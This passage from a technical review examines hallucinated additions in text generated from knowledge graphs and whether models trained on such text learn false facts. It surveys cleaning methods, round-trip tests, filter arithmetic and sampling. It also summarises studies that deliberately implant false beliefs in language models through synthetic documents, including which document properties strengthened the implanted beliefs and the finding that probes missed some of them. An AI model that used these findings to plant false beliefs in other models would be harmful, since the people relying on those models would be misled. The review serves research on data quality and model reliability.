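GraphNarrative, the dataset in Shi, Zhu and colleagues' *Hallucination Mitigation in Natural Language Generation from Large-Scale Open-Domain Knowledge Graphs* (2023), pairs 8.7 million Wikipedia sentences with Freebase triples. Three annotators read 100 pairs and found that each sentence contained, on average, 1.163 entities and 1.340 relations that were missing from the triples. Priyanka and colleagues give figures for three datasets, taken from a 2025 study by Jie He and colleagues.

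| Dataset | Unsupported entities per pair | Unsupported relations per pair |
|---|---|---|
| TEKGEN pairs | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| EventNarrative | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| GraphNarrative | 0.62 | 0.74 |

The figures for GraphNarrative are a little over half of what Shi and colleagues found in the same dataset. Because the counts disagree this much, the smaller differences between datasets mean little. All the counts show far more additions than in WebNLG, where Priyanka and colleagues consider them negligible. The annotators didn't check whether the additions were true, but most probably are, since people wrote these sentences for Wikipedia.

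The text in *EventNarrative* (Colas, Sadeghian and colleagues, 2021) contains information missing from the paired triples, despite a filter meant to prevent this. Colas and colleagues matched Wikipedia articles about events with Wikidata and repeatedly removed sentences that mentioned fewer than two of the graph's entities, which left 224,428 pairs of texts and graphs. A sentence that mentions two of the graph's entities can still mention a third that isn't in the graph, and they acknowledge that gaps in Wikidata cause this.

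### Cleaning the pairs and changing the training

Shi and colleagues remedy this by trimming each sentence to the part its triples support. Their method parses the sentence into a grammatical tree and finds the shortest path through it between each triple's subject and object. It keeps everything from the leftmost word on any of these paths to the rightmost. For example, the triples for the backup tool FlyBack give its type, its operating system and the software it is based on. The method cuts the end of the Wikipedia sentence, "and modeled loosely after Apple's Time Machine", because no triple mentions it.

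Trimming does not remove additions in the middle of a sentence. If the input contains only Neff Maiava's two dates, trimming should remove the description that follows them. But if the triples also include "professional wrestler", the program has to keep everything up to those words, including the unsupported "American Samoan".

Three people compared the texts that T5-large generated for 100 graphs after training with and without trimming. They did not know which version they were reading. The figures are averages per text.

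| | Without trimming | With trimming |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported entities in the training pairs | 1.163 | 0.306 |
| Unsupported relations in the training pairs | 1.340 | 0.453 |
| Unsupported entities in the output | 1.643 | 0.260 |
| Unsupported relations in the output | 1.363 | 0.300 |
| Relations left out of the output | 0.240 | 0.370 |

This is the clearest evidence that cleaner pairs lead to a more faithful generator. Given only Arthur Morry's place of death, the first version wrote that Morry "died in Brisbane, Queensland, aged 79", and the second wrote that he died in Brisbane. Shi and colleagues identify the age as false. The first version also added a genre and a release year for the film *Goldie Gets Along*, and they found that the year was false. So a generator that learns from mostly true additions can still fabricate facts.

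Trimming made the second version leave out more relations and make slightly more grammatical errors. One of its outputs was just "US Naval Academy in Annapolis, Maryland."

Cleaning the references has also worked for chart descriptions, where extra content causes the same problem. In *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization*, ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues (2023) report that cleaning the training data with an entailment check significantly reduced the unsupported content found in a human evaluation.

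Hashem and colleagues left the references as they were and changed the training. One change was contrastive learning, which teaches a model to tell good examples from bad ones. They made a good example by translating the reference into German and back, and used references for other inputs as bad examples. The added loss is

−log [exp(cos(h, h⁺)) ÷ Σ exp(cos(h, h⁻))]

where h, h⁺ and h⁻ are the model's internal representations of the reference, the good example and the bad ones, and cos measures how similar two representations are. Minimizing this moves the reference closer to its paraphrase and away from the other texts. However, the paraphrase keeps the reference's own additions, so this step can't treat them as errors.

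The other change addressed those additions more directly, using a program to score how well each reference matched its triples and label it as having low, medium or high hallucination. The generator trained with this label in its input, and it always received "low" when writing new text.

Using both changes raised the FactCC score on the house data to 63.6, compared with 52.7 for the best existing generator. Contrastive learning alone reached 63.0, and the labels alone reached 53.0. On GenWiki, the two together scored 82.9, three points above ordinary training. The gain was largest on the data with the worst references, but with a score of 63.6, a lot of the text generated for the house data was still unsupported.

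Staged fine-tuning trains a generator first on loosely matched pairs of text and triples, then on exactly matched ones, as Google did for KELM. Wang, Yavuz and colleagues (2021), in *Stage-wise Fine-tuning for Graph-to-Text Generation*, trained models on 542,192 loosely matched Wikipedia pairs and then on WebNLG. They expected the Wikipedia stage to reduce fabrication, because a generator trained on more relations should guess less often. In one example, T5-large trained only on WebNLG invented a university affiliation, but the staged version didn't. On WebNLG's development set, the Wikipedia stage raised T5-large's BLEU score from 60.0 to 61.3 but lowered T5-base's from 61.2 to 60.9.

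Wang and colleagues didn't count additions, so their results don't show whether the first stage prevents more inventions than it causes. The first stage may have caused one of the errors they report, in which the staged T5-large was given an asteroid's epoch, the reference date for its orbital data, and wrote that the asteroid "was born" on that day.

Trimming affects BLEU much less once a generator has also trained on exact pairs. After a final stage of training on WebNLG, Shi and colleagues' T5-large scored 61.5 when it had first trained on trimmed GraphNarrative sentences and 60.3 when it had first trained on the originals. They leave a human comparison of trimming and staged fine-tuning to future work.

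A current model that is prompted rather than fine-tuned can still learn to add unsupported content from the examples in its prompt. Hashem and colleagues found that, without examples, ChatGPT described houses much more faithfully than their own generator. When given three of the estate agents' advertisements as examples, ChatGPT added unsupported content in the same style and did worse than their generator. Developers should therefore check prompt examples for unsupported content as carefully as training pairs.

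### Testing a whole dataset by round trip

Counting additions by hand is slow, and an automatic score needs reliable reference pairs, which a loosely matched dataset doesn't have. Mousavi, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Construction of Paired Knowledge Graph*, propose a round-trip test instead. They train a generator and an extractor on the same dataset. The generator turns triples into text, the extractor turns that text back into triples, and a program compares the result with the original triples. They also run the test from text to triples and back.

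To validate the test, they randomly inserted, deleted or replaced triples in WebNLG. As noise rose from zero to 50%, the F1 score for recovering triples fell from 91.4 to 81.2. They then compared several datasets, including their own, LAGRANGE, which has 3 million Wikipedia sentences.

| Dataset | Triples recovered, F1 | Text recovered, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | 91.4 | 45.1 |
| LAGRANGE | 84.3 | 47.5 |
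| TEKGEN pairs | 73.9 | 28.1 |
| T-REx, matched automatically | 67.5 | 21.4 |
| Wikipedia, triples by ChatGPT | 58.3 | 68.8 |
| Wikipedia, triples by Guanaco | 41.5 | 78.0 |

Neither score is enough alone. Suppose the generator turns Maiava's two dates into a sentence that also calls him an Albanian actor. An extractor trained on the same loosely matched pairs may have learned to ignore occupations. It would then return only the two dates, and the round trip would get a perfect score. Starting from text is more likely to expose the problem, because the extractor drops "professional wrestler" from the real sentence and the generator has to reconstruct the sentence without it.

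But text is also easy to recover from triples that copy it. For example, Guanaco, an open language model, turned a sentence about the band Kittie into triples that included the object "Morgan Lander lead vocalist one of Kittie's guitarists Tanya Candler bass".

The kind of text in a dataset also affects its score. Mousavi and colleagues' most effective cleaning step removed sentences that were long for their number of triples, a crude but easy way to find additions. It raised the BLEU score from 34.6 to 46.3, but it also left shorter sentences in the test set. The models from before and after this step scored 46.0 and 46.3 when tested on the same LAGRANGE sentences, and 26.5 and 28.1 on TEKGEN's sentences. The finished LAGRANGE models scored 28.6 on TEKGEN's sentences, barely above the 28.1 of models trained on the TEKGEN pairs.

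Most of LAGRANGE's apparent lead therefore came from easier test sentences. A developer who uses round trips to choose between two generated corpora should test both pairs of models on the same texts, from outside both corpora.

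## Whether a language model learns the false facts in its training text

Extractors and generators trained on mismatched pairs learn general tendencies, such as leaving facts out or adding them. In knowledge injection, the concern is whether the model learns specific false facts, such as whether it will repeat the claim that Neff Maiava is an Albanian actor after training on text that says so.

No published experiment appears to show whether a language model learns the fabricated facts in text generated from triples. Such an experiment would have to count the fabricated facts in a corpus, train a model on that corpus and then test the model on the same facts. Earlier projects came close but left out a step. REALM retrieved KELM's sentences without learning to predict them, and Moiseev and colleagues trained T5 to predict only the names and values that came from the triples.

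The closest evidence comes from two kinds of study. Some researchers have deliberately trained models on false statements and checked whether the models repeated them. Others have estimated how many errors a synthetic corpus contains and tested the trained model's overall performance. The deliberate falsehoods are much more frequent and more uniform than a generator's mistakes, so they show what a model can learn, but not how often it will learn a generator's accidental errors.

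### How much of the text is false

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the share of false text and measured how often models gave the false answer. They chose 52 well-established facts and paired each correct answer with a plausible wrong one, such as "ball" for the puck in hockey or Marseille for the capital of France. They generated the wrong answers with GPT-5 and checked them. They then put each answer into many short passages in the style of encyclopedias, news reports, forum posts, social media and academic papers. In one academic-style passage, hockey players hit a ball "typically manufactured from vulcanized rubber".

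The researchers continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on nothing but these passages.

| Passages with the false answer | Questions the models answered with it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, up to about 64% |

(The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for everything from half upward, but the detailed results show this only at nine tenths and above.)

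Typically, another 25% to 35% of the answers matched neither option, whatever the share of false text. Among the rest, the share of false answers roughly matched the share of false passages. When half the passages were false, about 30 of every 70 of these answers were false, or 43%. When a tenth were false, it was about 7 of every 70, or 10%. The models had presumably seen the correct answers many times in their original pretraining, but this made them at most slightly more likely to answer correctly.

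The 5–9% is hard to interpret because Churina and colleagues don't report the same figure for models trained only on true passages. Small models make mistakes anyway, and some of those mistakes would match the false answer by chance.

A model tended to keep giving the correct answer to a question through a long stretch of training and then change it suddenly. When all the passages were false, the first visible shift came after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. Answers about common, concrete facts shifted more than answers about specialised facts or facts tied to a date, even with the same amount of false text.

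The models also generated explanations that fit the false facts they had learned. When asked to justify the wrong atomic number for helium, one gave the explanation that helium has 4 protons. After longer training on false passages, the answers were still wrong, but the explanations became repetitive fragments. Scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, stayed mostly stable, so a developer who ran only that benchmark could have missed these problems.

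The altered model retained some trace of the correct answers. When the researchers copied an unaltered model's internal activity into one of the altered model's later layers, the correct answer again became more probable than the false one in up to 56.8% of cases. This worked less well the more strongly the altered model favored the false answer.

False facts are probably less concentrated in a corpus generated from triples than in Churina and colleagues' collection. Their full collection has 147,884 passages and prompts about 212 facts, or about 700 per fact, so even the 10% condition means around 70 false passages about the same fact. Those passages all give the same wrong answer, and they aren't mixed with ordinary text. A generator working from triples might get a birth date wrong in only a few passages.

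### Facts the model does not already know

Knowledge injection is mostly used to teach a model facts it lacks, so the training text may not conflict with anything the model has already learned. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, compared known and unknown facts. They took 400 triples for each of five relations from T-REx, a collection based on Wikidata, and replaced every object with a wrong one. For example, (Germany, capital, Berlin) became (Germany, capital, Paris). They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on only the false versions.

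The training had two phases. The first repeatedly trained the model on each subject and object joined by a made-up symbol instead of the relation. The second fine-tuned it on ordinary wordings such as "The capital of Germany is", which taught it what the symbol meant. Before the first phase, the model could reliably answer questions about 30% of the original facts. The researchers counted these as known and the rest as unknown.

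| Answer after training on false triples | Known facts | Unknown facts |
|---|---|---|
| False answer, alone or with the true one | 66.3% | 55.6% |
| True answer only | 12.2% | 7.1% |
| Neither | 21.4% | 37.2% |

The model gave the false answer for more than half of the unknown facts. Knowing a fact beforehand didn't prevent this. For 37.2% of known facts, the model still gave the true answer but also gave the false one, and for 29.1% it gave only the false one. It also gave the right answer for 7.1% of unknown facts, even though the training text never stated them. It probably knew some of these already but failed the strict test used to sort known facts from unknown ones.

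This resembles a graph with wrong triples, such as the one for Stan Lee's date of death, more than a generator that adds claims missing from the triples, because every statement about each fact was false and the model trained on them many times.

Another part of the same paper is more relevant to invented details. Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4 make up people, books and places, and then trained the model on 100 fictional facts for each of five relations. A fictional fact resembles a fabricated fact about an obscure person, because the model has learned nothing that contradicts it. In ordinary fine-tuning, the researchers varied the number of wordings:

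- Ten passes over one wording of each fact gave 52% accuracy.
- One pass over ten wordings of each fact gave 91%.

Each fact appeared ten times in both runs, so the variety of wording accounts for most of the difference between them, although the ten wordings were also longer on average. Developers vary the wording of generated text for this reason, but a model would also learn a false addition better if it recurred in new wordings.

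The model may need fewer than ten encounters to learn a fact. In the first training phase for 100 made-up book authors, it could complete 48% of the facts after three passes and all of them after six, as long as the prompt used the made-up symbol. No figures are published for fewer than three passes. The training text contained little besides these facts, so a sentence that appears three times among millions of others would probably have less effect.

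### Errors that agree with one another

In both experiments, the false statements about a fact always agreed, but a generator's errors may contradict each other. If it makes up an occupation each time it writes about Maiava, he could be an actor in one passage and a politician in another.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether agreement matters, using mathematics problems. A program wrote 5,000 problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus the errors were random. In another they all followed one false rule for each type of problem. Krestnikov then trained small models from scratch and measured how much probability they gave the correct solution:

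share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)]

The sum covers every wrong solution the program could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would split the probability equally between the correct solution and the wrong one, so its share would be 50%.

Of two models with 86 million parameters, the one trained with random errors showed a 59.0% preference for the correct solution over the false one, and the one trained with errors that followed one rule showed 48.8%. Most of the shortfall below 50% arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Training with random errors therefore left a modest preference for the truth, while training with consistent errors left none. When the models wrote their own solutions, 52.8% were correct after training with random errors and 35.5% after training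 with consistent ones.

The sum in the formula matters because a model may spread its probability for wrong solutions over, say, ten possibilities. The correct solution will then easily be more probable than any one of them, even if the model has no preference for the truth. Comparing the correct solution with only the error that appeared in the corpus raises the figure from 59.0% to 77.6%. Krestnikov relied on comparisons of this kind in an earlier version and has since withdrawn several conclusions, including the claim that models resist a false rule more strongly the more complicated it is. The "compression" in the title is now a motivation for the experiments, which do not establish it.

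The preference for truth over random errors also appeared in larger models of a different design, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Their correct share was 54–57% with random errors and 49–51% with a consistent rule. In a further test, the wrong solution was predictable because it depended on a single digit in the problem. The correct share then fell to 43–45%, although the correct solution still had a higher probability than the specific wrong one used in the corpus.

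The model favored the truth over just one consistent rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the remaining steps correct. The correct share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception.

The frequency of errors in the training text matters more when the errors are consistent with one another. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, models favored the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% they favored it in 90%. Random errors had less effect. With four different wrong solutions for every correct one, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct solution a 36% share, more than the 20% that frequency alone would predict.

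Some generator errors are consistent in this way, such as a template that swaps the subject and object of every triple with a given relation, or an outdated chief executive's name that the generator repeats across passages. A subtler case would be a generator that guesses occupations from other details, for example by describing people born in Nashville as musicians. Because these errors are predictable, Krestnikov's evidence suggests that a model would tend to learn them.

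Scattered errors about people may not be as harmless as random errors in arithmetic. Correct solutions to mathematics problems follow rules, so a model that learns the rules can predict them. But a model can't infer a person's occupation from their date of birth. The true occupation may therefore have no advantage over a made-up one, except that true statements agree with each other, which helps only if the training text contains true statements.

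Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose, using Wikipedia paragraphs with consistent substitutions, such that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of true and altered text favored the true version of new paragraphs in 46% to 49% of pairs, again showing no preference. The matching test with random substitutions was uninformative because there were too many possible false versions to add up.

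Agreement also mattered in a much larger model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on documents that supported one false claim at a time, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For each claim, they used a language model to write 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages.

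The trained models used the false claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and in estimates that depended only indirectly on those claims. For most claims, the models still gave the false version when the prompt included a warning that their fine-tuning had included something false. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as a different law of gravity, were less robust.

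To find out what made the documents effective, Slocum and colleagues started with poor ones that were vague, contradicted the intended story in places and contained leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Claude, Anthropic's language model, then revised them with one goal at a time. Making the documents consistent with the story or stating the claim more directly led to much stronger learning, while making them look more realistic helped far less.

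The researchers also changed the people and institutions in the finished documents, but it made no difference to learning whether these were real and respected, fictional or missing. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened learning somewhat on some tests. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will give less weight to a claim in a made-up forum reply than to one in an encyclopedia article.

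Learning these false claims took far more text than learning Wu and colleagues' fictional facts. Slocum and colleagues tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and the false answers usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because most of Slocum and colleagues' claims contradicted something the model already knew, half their training text was ordinary web pages, and their model was much larger. Still, the results show that there is no fixed number of repetitions at which a model learns a false fact.

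The plausibility of a false claim partly explains how well a model learns it. Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to each false claim in a multiple-choice question. This accounted for around 60% of the variation in how well the claims were learned on most tests. A generator's inventions should usually score high on this measure, because a generator writes likely text, and a downstream model that learned from similar text will probably give the same claims high probability. Nobody has tested that link, but "actor" is clearly a more plausible occupation for a stranger than most.

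Plausible falsehoods can also be hard to find once a model has learned them. The researchers trained a smaller Llama model on 20 true and 20 false claims, then trained simple classifiers to tell true from false using the model's internal activity. The classifiers identified most of the false claims but missed all of those about events after the model's original training ended, which contradicted nothing the model already knew.

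### Twenty passages about one person

The experiments suggest looking at the text about each fact separately, because a corpus-wide error rate doesn't show the large difference between facts the triples supply and facts the generator makes up.

Suppose a generator writes 20 passages about one person. The triples include a date of birth, which the generator gets wrong 3% of the time. They don't include an occupation, but the generator adds a false one in 8% of passages. Both rates are hypothetical, though hand checks of a current model's output have found unsupported additions at a rate of about 8%, and LLM judges missed nearly all of them. If the errors in different passages are independent, the expected results are as follows.

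| | Date of birth | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Passages with the true value | 19.4 | 0 |
| Passages with a false value | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Chance of at least one false value | 46% | 81% |
| False share of all statements on the subject | 3% | 100% |

The last two rows are calculated from the other figures. The chance that at least one of the 20 passages contains an invented occupation is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or 81%. For a false date, it is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. The false share of the dates is 0.6 ÷ 20, or 3%, and that of the occupations is 1.6 ÷ 1.6, or 100%.

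The correct date of birth appears about 19 times, and these mentions contradict any wrong version. The occupation appears once or twice, and nothing in the text contradicts it.

The arithmetic above suggests that the model will learn the invented occupation more readily than the wrong date. Churina and colleagues' results support this inference, because their models' answers roughly followed the proportions of true and false text about each fact. Wu and colleagues' results also support it, because their model easily learned fictional facts when nothing conflicted with them.

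The evidence is weaker on whether the model will learn the occupation at all, because none of these experiments measured what happens after one or two mentions. If the two passages name different occupations, the model may learn neither. If the person is well known, the model may already have learned the correct occupation in pretraining. Wu and colleagues found that such knowledge gave little protection against learning false facts, but only after heavy training on false statements alone.

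A model is more likely to learn false facts from a larger corpus. One project described earlier used 200 to 300 short documents per entity in each language. With 200 passages and the same error rates, the date would be right 194 times and wrong 6 times, and an invented occupation would appear 16 times in varied wording. Ten mentions were enough for a model to learn 91% of Wu and colleagues' fictional facts, although their training was far more concentrated. Training on a 20-passage corpus several times would also add mentions, but the wording would not vary between passes.

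Whether those 16 mentions agree depends on the generator. One that picks an occupation at random would produce a mixture, while one that always picks the most likely occupation might write "actor" every time. Making a generator less random could therefore make its fabricated facts more consistent and easier to learn.

Adding the true occupation to the triples gives the generator the fact it was missing. It also means that if the generator still gets the occupation wrong in one passage, the other passages will contradict the mistake.

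### Models that improved despite errors in their text

Some models have learned a great deal from synthetic text that contained mistakes. The best-documented example comes from EntiGraph, the method mentioned earlier for writing about how the people, places and ideas in a document relate. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) used it with GPT-4 to turn 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, into 455 million tokens of new text.

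They then continued pretraining the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the new text for two passes and tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the original books, which it couldn't consult. Its accuracy rose from 39.49% to 56.22% and was still rising as the amount of synthetic text grew. Training on the original books alone lowered the score, and training on repeated paraphrases of them raised it much less for the same amount of text.

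The first version of the paper mentions an informal check in which the researchers read a few of the books, compared some of the generated text with them and found no errors. *Continually self-improving AI*, Zitong Yang's thesis, reports a more systematic audit, in which members of the research team labeled 150 random sentences from the corpus. They judged 53.2% to be subjective, such as interpretations of a story, and found that the source supported 94.4% of the others (95% confidence interval 88.9% to 98.6%).

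This is reassuring, but the sample is small. Only about 70 of the sentences were factual, so the 94.4% means that around four were unsupported. Some of those may be true, which the audit didn't check. Even a low rate can leave many errors in a large corpus. About 2.6% of all the sentences in the audit were factual and unsupported, which would come to several hundred thousand sentences in the full 455 million tokens if a sentence averages 25 tokens.

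EntiGraph also puts the whole document in the generator's prompt, rather than a few triples, so the generator can look up a character's occupation instead of guessing. The audit is therefore weak evidence of the error rate for text written from triples. Yang and colleagues warn that harder material, such as a complex research paper, could lead to more fabrication.

Another of their tests comes closer to measuring how false statements affect the trained model. They fine-tuned the EntiGraph model to follow instructions and asked it to summarise the books from memory. GPT-4 split the summaries into claims and checked each against the book. When asked for longer summaries, the EntiGraph model included more of the important points and only slightly more false claims, at a level similar to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model trained on the original books added many more false claims and few important points.

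Training on EntiGraph text thus made the model more accurate about the books than training on the books themselves, even though the books contain no generator errors. But nobody checked the false claims in the summaries against the synthetic corpus, which could show whether the model learned a false claim from one of the unsupported sentences or produced it on its own.

When Llama 3.1 8B generated the training text instead of GPT-4, accuracy still rose steadily with more text but stayed lower throughout. A weaker generator might make more errors, which could explain some of the gap. The thesis reports no audit of Llama's text, so the gap could just as well come from less useful writing.

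Yang and colleagues' mathematical explanation for the gains assumes that the generator never makes anything up. The explanation represents what a model knows as a table with an entry for every pair of things, set to 1 if the model knows how they are related and 0 if not. Training on a sentence about a pair changes its entry to 1. The generator can add a pair only when a chain of relations in the source connects the two. If we dropped that restriction and kept the rest, a fabricated relation would enter the table in the same way as a true one.

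The thesis also covers synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which uses far less reliable text. This method starts with a fixed collection of real documents and doesn't use a stronger model to write new ones. Instead, a model learns the connections between related documents in the collection and uses them to generate new documents. A second round of pretraining then uses both the real and the generated text. Depending on the run, 8.65% to 15.09% of the generated documents had factual errors, compared with 1.81% of the real ones.

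Models pretrained with this text still did better on general benchmarks than models pretrained with the same amount of compute on repeated real documents. The benefit of more varied text therefore outweighed any harm from an error rate five to eight times that of real text.

General benchmarks are a poor way to detect individual false facts, though. Most of their questions are about things that many real documents describe, so the model would have many other documents to learn from besides one mistaken synthetic one. The errors were probably also spread across a huge range of subjects, with few repeated often enough to learn. Knowledge injection can lack both safeguards, because the generated passages may be the only text about a subject that the model ever sees, and they all come from the same generator, which may repeat an error across them.

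## Deciding how strictly to filter, and testing the trained model

A stricter filter removes more fabricated facts, but it also removes good text, including the only passage about some entities. Before training, a developer can estimate both effects with simple arithmetic and a hand-checked sample. To find out whether the remaining errors matter, the developer has to test the trained model.

### Filtering a million passages

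If a generator writes a million passages and puts an unsupported addition in 8% of them, the corpus has 80,000 flawed passages and 920,000 clean ones. Priyanka and colleagues found a rate of roughly 8% (9 in 110) when they checked Nemotron's texts by hand.

The most accurate entailment check described earlier, the DeBERTa model that Rogulsky and colleagues tested, accepted 94.35% of the faithful texts and, by calculation, 10.4% of the flawed ones. Now apply the same acceptance rates to the million passages:

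- About 8,300 of the 80,000 flawed passages pass.
- About 868,000 of the 920,000 clean passages pass, so the check discards about 52,000 clean ones.
- The flawed share of what remains is 8,300 ÷ 876,300, or about 0.95%.

An LLM judge may do far worse. When DeepSeek judged Nemotron's texts, it caught one of the nine flawed texts and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 101. KELM's filter dropped only the lowest-scoring 1% of sentences. Dropping 1% of a million passages, 80,000 of them flawed, would leave at least 70,000 flawed passages among the remaining 990,000.

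| Filter | Flawed passages left | Clean passages discarded | Flawed share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80,000 | 0 | 8.0% |
| Lowest-scoring 1%, at best | 70,000 | 0 | 7.1% |
| LLM judge | 71,100 | 45,500 | 7.5% |
| Entailment check | 8,300 | 52,000 | 0.95% |

The judge discards nearly as much clean text as the entailment check but removes few flawed passages. Its catch rate is very uncertain because the test included only nine flawed texts. It caught one of them, so its true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 48%, which would leave between 4.5% and 8.4% of the remaining corpus flawed. The flawed share can rise above 8% because a judge that catches almost nothing still discards clean passages.

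The 0.95% figure is optimistic because the flawed texts in Rogulsky and colleagues' test had whole extra triples, which are easier to catch than small additions such as "devout". If the entailment check caught only half of such additions and discarded the same share of clean text, 4.4% of the remaining passages would be flawed.

The corpus-wide share also doesn't show the risk for a single fact. In the earlier example of 20 passages about one person, each with an 8% chance of an invented occupation, the chance of at least one invention was 81%. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − 0.08 × 0.104)²⁰, or about 15%, with the entailment check and 77% with the judge. These figures hold only if a check's mistakes are independent, but a check that misses "actor" in one passage will probably miss it in the next. Repeated inventions, which a model learns most easily, may therefore pass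 the filter together.

### What to do with flagged passages

The simplest option is to drop every passage the entailment check flags. That removes about 124,000 of the million passages, 42% of which are clean. A person with 20 passages loses two or three on average and is still well covered, but an entity with only one passage has a 12% chance of disappearing from the corpus. The risk may be higher for rare entities, because they often have few triples, which leaves the generator more gaps to fill.

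Regenerating the flagged passages restores most of this coverage. If the new versions pass at the same rate as the first ones, a single retry brings the corpus back to about 985,000 passages without changing the share that are flawed.

Some inputs cause errors every time, however. Suppose the developer asks for an obituary, the triples contain no occupation, and the generator always makes one up. Each version has a 10.4% chance of passing the check, so there is a 42% chance that at least one of five attempts passes. Retrying until something passes therefore favors errors that the check can't detect. It is safer to retry once and then change the input, either by adding the missing triple or by using a template.

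Trimming removes the unsupported claim and keeps the rest. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) applies a version of this to question answering. If an answer is less factual than required, a program removes content step by step, starting with the claims the model is least confident in, until the answer reaches the required level. The researchers used the edited answers to train a model to answer at different levels of factuality.

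With text written from triples, the program could instead remove only the parts that the triples don't support. The Maiava passage would keep its two dates, so Maiava would stay in the corpus. But this trimming also removes true additions, such as "American Samoan", and it requires a check that can locate the unsupported words. If a language model rewrites the remaining claims as a passage, the developer has to check that passage too.

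Outside verification keeps the true additions, but it depends on finding a source. In the factuality analysis in the thesis *Continually self-improving AI*, 32% to 34% of the synthetic documents and 31% of the real ones had "undefined factuality". These documents were mainly opinion or about personal, obscure or unverifiable entities.

Text written from triples should contain less opinion, but it may cover many obscure entities. If the developer deletes every addition that has no source, rare entities will lose the most detail. The developer can save searches by looking up the most frequent additions first, since they are the most likely to affect the model.

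Starting from source passages avoids some of this work. In *It's All Training* (2026), every fact the model is supposed to memorise comes from a real Wikipedia passage. The paper argues that methods without such a check, including EntiGraph, pass the generator's fabricated facts on to the trained model. But Wikipedia passages can't cover an entity that is in the knowledge graph but not in Wikipedia.

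A project can vary its filtering by entity, dropping flagged passages about well-covered entities and using trimming or templates for entities with only one or two passages. This keeps rare entities in the corpus without much extra work.

### How many passages to read by hand

To estimate how many errors a filter left in a particular corpus, someone has to read a random sample of the passages that passed, because the filter's published accuracy doesn't show this.

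Suppose the reader finds no errors in 300 passages. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives p = 0.99%, so the reader can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 passages with no errors. The size of the corpus makes almost no difference as long as it is much larger than the sample.

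If 0.95% of passages are flawed, as in the example corpus, a sample of 300 would contain about three flawed passages on average, with a 6% chance of containing none. Finding three would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.2% to 2.9%. A sample of this size can distinguish a rate of 1% from 8%, but not from 2%.

Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, show how to use confidence intervals to find the smallest adequate sample. They also recommend acceptance sampling, in which the developer sets a limit on errors in advance and accepts or rejects the whole batch instead of estimating its error rate. This can cut the required sample by up to half.

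The limit should allow for a few errors. A developer could read 300 passages and accept the corpus only if none is flawed, or read 775 and accept it if at most three are flawed. Under either rule, a corpus with a 1% error rate would be wrongly accepted only about 5% of the time. But a corpus with a 0.1% error rate would pass 74% of the time under the first rule and 99% under the second, so the larger sample makes the developer much less likely to reject a good corpus.

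A developer can also sample individual claims instead of whole passages. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) takes a similar approach to links between names in a text and database entries. It treats each link as a triple and estimates accuracy with sampling methods designed for knowledge graphs. The estimate has to be unbiased, meaning it would average out to the true accuracy over many samples. Picking passages because they look interesting or varied can bias it.

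Rare entities need their own sample. If they account for 5% of passages, a random 300 will include about 15 passages about them, and finding no errors in those 15 only shows that the rate is below about 18%. Readers also miss errors. If they notice 80% of added facts, finding none in 300 passages shows that the true rate is below about 1.25%, not 1%.

### Filtering by what the model already knows

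A filter can also use the internal activity of the model that will train on the text. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares this kind of filter with one that checks claims against documents.

The experiment used three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. It covered biographies, the plots of books and films, and medical terms. Each model wrote ten texts about each entity, and another language model split them into single claims. The researchers then filtered the claims in two ways:

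- The external filter was an entailment check against reference text from Wikipedia.
- The internal filter was a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity as it processed a claim and predicted whether the claim was supported. It had learned from examples about other entities, labeled by the entailment check.

A language model joined the remaining claims into new texts, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on these texts. They kept the number of claims equal for both filters so that neither could score higher just by producing shorter texts. They then asked for biographies of people who weren't in the training data. The table gives the percentage of claims in these biographies that Wikipedia supported.

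| Fine-tuning text | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 25.5 | 31.6 |
| Wikipedia | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| Wikipedia, internal filter | 66.9 | 42.6 | No claims passed |
| Model's own text, random selection | 53.4 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| Model's own text, external filter | 69.5 | 57.8 | 60.5 |
| Model's own text, internal filter | 76.6 | 62.1 | 65.9 |

On the models' own text, the internal filter did better than the external filter for every model and subject, by 0.1 to 7.9 points. It did so even though it let through more false claims and the final scores came from the same entailment check that the external filter used.

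The researchers suggest that training on unfamiliar claims encourages a model to make claims about things it doesn't know. Consistent with this, the internal filter's advantage was generally largest for rarer entities.

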